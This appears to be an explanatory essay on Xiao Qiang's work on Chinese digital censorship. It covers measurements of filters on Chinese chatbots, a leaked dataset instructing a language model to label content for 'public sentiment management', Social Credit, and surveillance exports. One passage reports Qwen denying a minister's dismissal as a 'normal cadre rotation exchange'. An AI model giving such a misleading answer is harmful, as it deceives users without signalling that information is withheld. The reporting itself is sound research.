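A user who saw only the screen might have concluded that the connection had failed or that the model refused to discuss Xi. The network traffic shows that neither happened. The main advantage of network measurement over saved posts is that it can identify the step at which a text disappeared and the company whose system removed it. It can't show why Alibaba set the filter that way. A regulator may have demanded it, or the company may have preferred to block a harmless answer rather than risk an insulting one. A leaked order would be better evidence of the reason.

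### What the counts leave out

The researchers chose 186 queries that they expected the services to block, so the counts don't show how often Baidu-Chat blocks ordinary conversation. They are useful mainly for comparing the five services on the same list.

Even that comparison covers only overt blocking, in which a filter outside the model stops a question or an answer. The authors did not count refusals that a model had learned to make itself, though they noticed 36 from DeepSeek, including some to a question about the Great Leap Forward, and 11 from Doubao. Doubao's low total therefore doesn't prove that it answers questions about Chinese politics freely, since it may have learned to avoid sensitive topics in ways the study did not measure.

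A chatbot can also give a misleading answer instead of refusing. When the researchers asked Qwen in Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had been dismissed, one of its five answers denied the dismissal and called it a "normal cadre rotation exchange". The other four acknowledged it and mentioned reports of an affair. The denial is arguably worse censorship than an error message, because it gives the user no sign that anything is missing. The researchers call these observations anecdotal and leave alignment to later research.

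They also ran the tests from the United States, and a smaller check in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found much the same behaviour. This is good evidence that the companies apply Chinese censorship to users abroad. Users in mainland China may face stricter filters.

These findings apply to the early 2025 versions of the services, which were changing even during the project. Baidu-Chat, for instance, began offering DeepSeek's models alongside its own.

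### Chinese models in 2026

Later tests suggest that outside filters are still in use. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked 19 models to write social media posts promoting various claims. Fifty of the claims were factual criticisms of China, for example that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. Each of these was worded four ways, making 200 requests per model. Moonshot's own filter stopped 55 of them before Kimi K3 could respond.

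Kimi K3 complied with 88 per cent of requests about uncontroversial facts and 24 per cent of those critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate fell from 96 to 18 per cent. But the rate for GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell only from 99 to 92 per cent, so Chinese models aren't always heavily censored. The tests were in English only, and writing a post is a different task from answering a question, so one can't infer a trend by comparing these percentages with those from 2025.

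The clearest evidence of a filter outside the model comes from a nonpolitical test. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested Kimi K2.6 on questions about company reports. Moonshot's own service refused 20 of them, but the same model answered all 20 through another company's service. Eight of the 20 concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive, so those refusals look like mistakes.

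Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or invented place. They also refused requests for help organizing people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the organizing supported the government. The study could not separate refusals learned in training from those produced by filters on the companies' servers. Many models from Chinese companies are free to download, and every copy includes the restrictions learned in training but not the server filters.

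### The leaked dataset

In March 2025, the month of the chatbot tests, a leak pointed to another use of language models, sorting what people publish. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found the data on an unsecured server linked to Baidu, according to China Media Project (2025). TechCrunch, an American technology news site, covered the leak on 26 March and asked Xiao to examine the data. The dataset held 133,000 pieces of content and was about 300 gigabytes, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

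Each item combined a text with an instruction for a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the text into one of 38 categories. Most were mundane, such as culture and sports. The instruction gave highest priority to military affairs, social developments and current political affairs. Taiwanese politics was the only specific example in the list. China Media Project pasted the instruction and an article into Baidu's chatbot and got back a category label in a format that other software could read.

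Most of the texts dated from 2024. They included official announcements, a story about a doctor imprisoned for false diagnoses, and advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025), a summary of TechCrunch's report, also lists political satire, corruption and labour disputes among the subjects.

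Xiao regarded the dataset as clear evidence that the Chinese authorities or organizations close to them want to use language models for repression, according to *Leaked AI Dataset Reveals China’s Censorship Ambitions* (Parvez, 2025). He contrasted this approach with the older system of keyword filters and human reviewers. A model trained on such instructions, he said in Global Voices, "would significantly improve the efficiency and granularity of state-led information control". For example, a language model can recognize a complaint about the police even if it contains none of the forbidden words that a keyword filter would catch.

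Nobody has established who made the dataset, and this weakens the conclusion more than Xiao's remarks suggest. Baidu rents servers to other companies, so a link to Baidu doesn't make Baidu the author. The purpose given in the instruction is "public opinion monitoring services", which in China is a commercial industry as well as a government function. Its clients include local governments and companies worried about their brands. The dataset is evidence of state policy if a regulator ordered the 38 categories, but if a contractor designed them to win customers, it shows what the contractor thought would sell. The military and political priorities make an official client likely but don't show who it was.

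The data also don't show that anyone used the system or deleted a post because of it. No second leak has yet backed up the data, though one did back up the order about Li Wenliang's death. Xiao's "would" fits what such a system could do, but "clear evidence" overstates how well the data show whose intention it was.

### Old filters, new models

The leak and the chatbot study can look contradictory. The leaked dataset suggests that censors are replacing keyword lists with language models, but Ablove and colleagues found that the companies that make such models still rely on "traditional, dated blocking strategies" to control them.

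But the two kinds of system do different jobs. The dataset is for sorting existing articles, which can be done in the background, and an occasional wrong label does little harm. A chatbot's filter has to work while the user waits, and one forbidden sentence about Xi could get the company into trouble with the regulator. A crude rule that blocks the same question every time is easier to defend to an official than a more sophisticated model that is usually right, but it also blocks harmless answers, as Qwen's did.

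The chatbot filters seem to react to wording more than to meaning. Qwen blocked largely different questions in English than in Chinese. In English it blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, but in Chinese it usually answered both in full. A filter based on meaning would presumably have treated the translations alike.

The evidence also differs, since the dataset shows something under development in 2024 and the paper shows what five companies were running in March 2025. New methods also need not replace old ones. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes AI tools scanning and flagging material while human reviewers make the final decision, particularly in ambiguous cases. People are still necessary partly because recognizing coded language and slang often takes close familiarity with Chinese online culture.

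In the July 2026 interview with Radio Free Asia, Xiao said that Chinese technology companies had quickly applied twenty years of censorship experience to training their models. The chatbot study supports his claim about experience, but it measured the filters around the models, not their training.

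## His argument about digital authoritarianism, and the objections

### From hope to alarm

Xiao now writes about digital technology mainly as a means of control, but his early essays on the Chinese internet were hopeful. In "China's Virtual Revolution", which Taipei Times (2003) reprinted, he admitted that the government's online controls had been "largely effective" but still thought the internet was making people more aware of their rights. He pointed to new terms such as *weiquan* (defending rights) and to the case of Sun Zhigang, a young man who died in custody in Guangzhou that spring under a system for detaining migrants. After an online outcry, the government abolished the system. He also wrote that ordinary users could now report what they saw, which made it "almost impossible" to suppress important breaking news. In 2004 he went further and called China's course toward openness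 "irreversible".

He and Perry Link developed the argument in an essay for the January 2013 issue of the Journal of Democracy, which ChinaFile also published as *China at the Tipping Point?* The essay centres on a drunken-sounding dispute between a Party official and a girl's father in a Shenzhen restaurant in 2008, which ended with the official shouting "You people are farts to me!" A security camera recorded him, and internet users began calling themselves *pimin*, "fart people".

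Link and Xiao thought such jokes mattered most once they stopped being funny and became ordinary vocabulary. People who used *pimin* simply to mean ordinary people were taking for granted that they and their rulers belonged to different camps. Other users had begun to write of "your honourable state", meaning the officials' state and not their own. It was a short step from there to *gongmin* (citizen), a dignified word for a person with rights. That word could support a Chinese identity that did not depend on the Party.

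Link and Xiao considered the objection that online mockery is a safety valve that lets people vent without changing the system. They replied that satire of bullying and corruption spreads as widely as the abuses themselves and may prepare the ground for change. Their evidence was thin. They noted, for example, that Google results for "right to know" together with "high-speed train" had risen from 3.75 million to 13.5 million in a year, after a fatal rail crash. Such totals are rough counts of pages rather than people, and can't show that anyone's political identity had changed. Two months after Xi Jinping took over the Party, Link and Xiao concluded only that the possibility of political transformation was increasing, but they also thought that online public pressure on officials was unlikely to be dislodged.

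In the 2024 podcast interview with Magistad, Xiao spoke frankly about what he had got wrong. He said the hope for the internet had been genuine and that the dissident Liu Xiaobo had shared it, calling the internet a gift from God to the Chinese people. He said the state had instead absorbed the internet and strengthened its control by using it for surveillance. "That, we did not foresee," he said. He compared the state's approach to a nineteenth-century school of thought that wanted to adopt Western technology to preserve the Chinese political order.

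Xiao was admitting only that he had missed how much the state would gain from the internet itself, since he had already written about censorship and internet police as early as 2003. He also kept his faith in Chinese society. In 2019 he was still saying that ordinary people's habit of thinking of their interests as rights had grown too strong for the rulers to reverse.

### The argument of 2019

Xiao set out his new view in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019), again in the Journal of Democracy. He begins with the loss of anonymity. In December 2012 China's legislature required people to give their real names to register social media accounts or use the internet on a phone. The following September, the top court and prosecutors authorized up to three years in prison for posting a defamatory rumour that drew more than 500 reposts or 5,000 views.

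The same 2012 rules made companies do more to remove and report offending posts, and a 2016 cybersecurity law required them to give investigators information on request. Officials could summon a company's managers for a warning, and they held 678 of these meetings in 2016 and 2,003 in 2017. A company that did not improve could lose its licence, which gave companies good reason to delete too much.

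Once officials know who is behind an account, they can connect it to other records. Xiao described a network that had 176 million surveillance cameras in 2017, a police project to recognize voices on phone calls, and a DNA database with 54 million records. In Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, guidelines called for DNA from every resident aged 12 to 65. Household registrations and national identity numbers would tie much of this information to individuals.

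Xiao argued that officials could use the combined data to anticipate protests and surges of public opinion, and "identify and quash opposition in advance". He concluded that China was well on its way to a "responsive tyranny", "perhaps even a 'digital totalitarian state'", borrowing both phrases from The Economist. He left out the word "perhaps" when he testified to the Senate five months later.

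Xiao's evidence is much stronger on real names, company liability and data collection than on prediction. Laws, court rulings and official guidelines support the first three parts of his argument. For prediction, he relied mainly on a government plan in which officials expected AI to help maintain "social stability", and on what the technology might do. He gave no example of officials using a computer prediction to stop a protest.

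Later events also count against the strongest version of the claim. In 2022 people in China held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid restrictions. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), the Hong Kong activist and former legislator Nathan Law cites these protests as a sign that the government can be slow to react to forms of dissent it hasn't seen before. But one failure doesn't settle the question, since outsiders would rarely hear of protests that the police had prevented.

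### What became of Social Credit

Xiao's 2019 essay is least reliable on the Social Credit System, a government programme for tracking whether people and companies obey the law and pay their debts. He described a planned nationwide system that would "assess the conduct of every person in the country" and have an entry on each citizen in 2020. He wrote that such systems gave people a comprehensive score based on their finances and personal behaviour, and that poor scores had reportedly restricted more than 11 million people from buying airline tickets.

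Researchers have since found that the system was much messier. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, published by MERICS, a German research institute on China, reports that there would be no unified score for individuals and that the original plan had not included one. The system mainly targeted companies, and for individuals it dealt largely with unpaid debts. Various agencies kept their own blacklists, and several of these databases effectively shared only 10 to 25 per cent of their records with the central one. Alibaba's credit score, which Xiao had used as an example, was a separate commercial product. MERICS called Social Credit the "least digitised" of China's technology-driven monitoring projects.

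The travel bans also came from blacklists, which Szwajnoch (2025), in *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance*, treats as only partly within the Social Credit System. People who couldn't buy tickets had therefore probably been blacklisted, in most cases for debt, rather than given a low score in a national ranking. China still had no comprehensive score in April 2025, according to Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025), and NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* listed the planned national law as not yet enacted in January 2026.

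In Xiao's defence, Szwajnoch recalls that hardly anyone had studied the social credit system in 2019 and that reputable journals published similar accounts. But some specialists had already objected. After US Vice President Mike Pence called the system "Orwellian" in October 2018, the legal scholar Jamie Horsley replied that it did not exist as people generally portrayed it. Her article, *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, first ran in Foreign Policy.

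A better defence is that some places did build something close to what Xiao feared. About 19 of China's roughly 330 cities have their own scoring systems, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's “National Model” Social Credit System*, a summary of research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas. They studied a city of a million people that they call "Meritown". Every adult there starts with 1,000 points, and 389 rules add or subtract points for behaviour. Residents in the lowest class face police monitoring. A quarter of the 71 most severe offences are political, and most of those involve petitioning the local government, which is legal.

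MERICS also found that officials could misuse the national Social Credit system. In Inner Mongolia, they threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that taught in Mandarin. MERICS judged that other security platforms were more invasive and had fewer limits. Xiao's broader concern about surveillance therefore still holds, but the police databases he describes in his essay support it far better than Social Credit does.

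### Informers and machines

Surveillance in Meritown depends heavily on people, since neighbourhood and village staff report on matters such as how residents dispose of their rubbish. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, makes a similar point about China as a whole in his 2024 book *The Sentinel State*. Xiao recommended the book to Magistad and summarized its evidence, which comes largely from official documents. He said the government had organized tens of millions of informers, and that "these are not technology, these are humans".

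Xiao wrote little about informers in the 2019 essay, apart from two million "microblog monitors" who reported posts to the censors. If informers do much of the watching, digital technology may explain less of the Party's control than he suggested. The best reply is that informers and digital surveillance support each other. An informer may hear a remark that no camera records, and the police can then use phone and travel records to find out whom the speaker has met. Xiao seemed to accept this in 2024, when he presented Pei's book as a companion to one about surveillance technology. Nobody in this exchange has measured how much each method contributes.

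Law raises a different problem with AI censorship in an article for a Carnegie Endowment series, though Carnegie does not endorse his conclusions. He describes an "authoritarian data problem": the more a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent it has for training its filters. Posts from foreign platforms only partly fill the gap, because political discussion inside China sounds different. This is another reason the system still needs human reviewers, who cost money.

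Law advises Chinese users of foreign platforms to write plainly to avoid giving censors more coded language. The same reasoning might apply to China Digital Times' Grass-Mud Horse Lexicon, which could help a company train a filter to catch the jokes it explains.

Xiao has been more impressed by what AI censorship can do. In early 2020 he wrote that the authorities were using it to monitor "the entirety of Chinese public opinion online". That claim is hard to reconcile with Law's account, or with the crude chatbot filters that Xiao's co-authors later measured. But Law's data problem is most serious for a filter that learns only from censored posts. A large language model has already learned a lot about Chinese from other text, so censors can describe what they want it to find, as in the leaked dataset that Xiao examined. This probably narrows the gap that Law describes, although a new joke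 or a blank sheet of paper may still get through.

In a 2023 book chapter, Xiao wrote that AI "can be a force for good" as well as a tool for surveillance, censorship and manipulation. Radio Free Asia's headline for its July 2026 interview with him referred to "AI jujitsu" against a huge state machine, which suggests that he also thinks the state's opponents can use AI.

### What the censors fear

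In June 2024 Xiao told Columbia Journalism Review that Chinese censors don't delete everything, but that what they do delete is "all about the legitimacy" of the Party. He meant questions such as why the Party rules without elections and whom it really represents.

The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reached a different conclusion in a 2013 paper. They collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before the censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Posts that harshly criticized the government were no more likely to disappear than others. Censors concentrated on posts about events that might lead people to gather in the streets, and they removed these even when the writer supported the government. If the censors' only aim were to protect the Party's legitimacy, they should have removed the harsh criticism first.

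Xiao could reply that the posts dated from 2011, before Xi came to power and before the prison terms for spreading rumours. The later chatbot study also found blocking unrelated to collective action, as when Qwen withdrew a plain statement that Xi leads China. But Liu, Yu and colleagues found Chinese models more reluctant to help with organizing than with expressing opinions, which is close to King, Pan and Roberts's finding.

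Xiao's claim is also hard to disprove, because almost any protest challenges the Party's legitimacy in some way. The collective-action explanation makes more definite predictions and better explains why so much ordinary criticism stayed online in 2011. Legitimacy better explains why censors block a few subjects, such as Xi himself. Censorship of the 1989 killings fits both accounts, since censors have blocked words such as "candle" and "mourn" that people might use to organize a vigil as well as to remember the dead.

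### When control backfires

Xiao himself made one of the best arguments against the idea that the surveillance state is all-powerful. In February 2020, he borrowed the word "controlocracy" from the Norwegian political scientist Stein Ringen, who had used it to describe Xi's China in *The Perfect Dictatorship*. Xiao argued that the coronavirus outbreak showed how imperfect the dictatorship was (Xiao 2020).

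According to Xiao's essay in Taipei Times, the first case of COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan on 1 December 2019, and by the middle of the month the authorities had evidence that the virus could pass between people. They did not acknowledge the epidemic on national television until 20 January. In those seven weeks, the police punished eight health workers for trying to warn others, and the provincial government concealed the number of cases. About five million people had left Wuhan by the time the government announced a quarantine. Xiao concluded that censorship and bureaucratic secrecy had "squandered any opportunity" to contain the virus in time. No one could know whether an earlier response would have contained it, but the delay plainly made containment harder.

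This is hard to reconcile with the "responsive tyranny" he had described a year earlier. A government can collect enormous amounts of data about its citizens and still learn too late of a danger that its own officials are hiding. But the 2020 essay doesn't show that Xi's digital controls caused the failure. In 2003, long before most of the new technology existed, Xiao wrote that the government had covered up the SARS epidemic.

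He did not expect the failure to weaken control for long. He noted that millions of people were defying the censors after Li Wenliang's death, but predicted that the government would most likely use the outbreak to justify more surveillance.

### Surveillance abroad

In 2019, Xiao warned that Chinese apps keep restricting content when users travel, and that Beijing might export its surveillance and censorship methods to other authoritarian governments. He made a fuller case in *China's Role in Global Digital Repression* (Xiao, 2023), writing that Chinese companies had exported surveillance technology to at least 63 countries and that China trained foreign officials to manage public opinion and control civil society. He also cited a database covering 12 large Chinese technology companies, which listed 75 "smart city" or public safety projects abroad.

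The rules could spread too. Huawei and its Chinese partners had proposed a new technical standard for the internet to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and Xiao thought it would give governments far more control over online services. He dates the proposal to 2021, although the news report he cites appeared in March 2020. The standard would affect the internet only if others adopted it.

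These figures show that Chinese companies sell a lot of equipment, but not what the buyers do with it. Some of Xiao's other examples, such as 202 data centres and 56 undersea cables, have many ordinary uses. Law cites stronger evidence from InterSecLab, whose researchers analysed leaked material on Chinese exports of internet surveillance and censorship technology. In the systems they describe, AI flags suspicious users or traffic and human analysts decide how to respond.

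Pei is more doubtful about how far the whole system can spread. The podcast Democracy Paradox lists his Foreign Affairs article "Why China Can't Export Its Model of Surveillance". A foreign government can buy cameras, but that doesn't give it a ruling party with informers in every neighbourhood. Xiao's claim therefore holds up well for equipment and training, but less well for the "China model" as a whole.

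### Before the Senate and with Circle 19

Xiao made this argument to the US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations on 5 June 2019, at a hearing called "Rule by Fear: 30 Years After Tiananmen Square". In his *Testimony before the U.S.-Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* (2019), he asked the United States to look beyond individual companies to the whole Chinese surveillance industry and to disrupt its supply chains. He also wanted the United States to keep pressing for a full account of the people killed, detained and missing in 1989.

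He spoke to the senators as "a son of China, and a proud citizen of the United States", and warned them against treating the rivalry with China as a "clash of civilizations". He thought that idea could isolate the United States and become self-fulfilling. He said the conflict was between democracy and one-party dictatorship, and that Taiwan had shown that Chinese civilization and democracy were compatible.

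His later work with Circle 19 also challenges the idea that political freedom is foreign to China. The group is supported by Reporters Without Borders and has about 30 members, mostly journalists and other media specialists. Its name refers to Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on freedom of expression, and to China's May Fourth movement of 1919, according to BusinessWorld's *RSF leads launch of ‘Circle 19’ for right to information in China*. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Xiao joined in 2020, and the group held its first symposium in Paris in September 2023.

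On 4 June 2024, Circle 19 published a Statement of Principles backed by about fifty organizations, including China Digital Times and Human Rights in China. The statement describes the right to information as part of China's heritage, according to UHRP's *On 35th anniversary of Tiananmen, Circle 19 group launches landmark manifesto* (2024). Xiao pointed out to Columbia Journalism Review that Mao had written in favour of press freedom in the 1940s, when the Communists were still trying to win power.

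Xiao said the statement's main purpose was to "keep this message alive", which is a modest aim. The group also wants to help people in China reach blocked information, mostly through its members' own projects. Some members archive censored articles, and others develop software for getting past the Great Firewall. Xiao said some of them could not discuss their work in detail because doing so would make them too easy to target.
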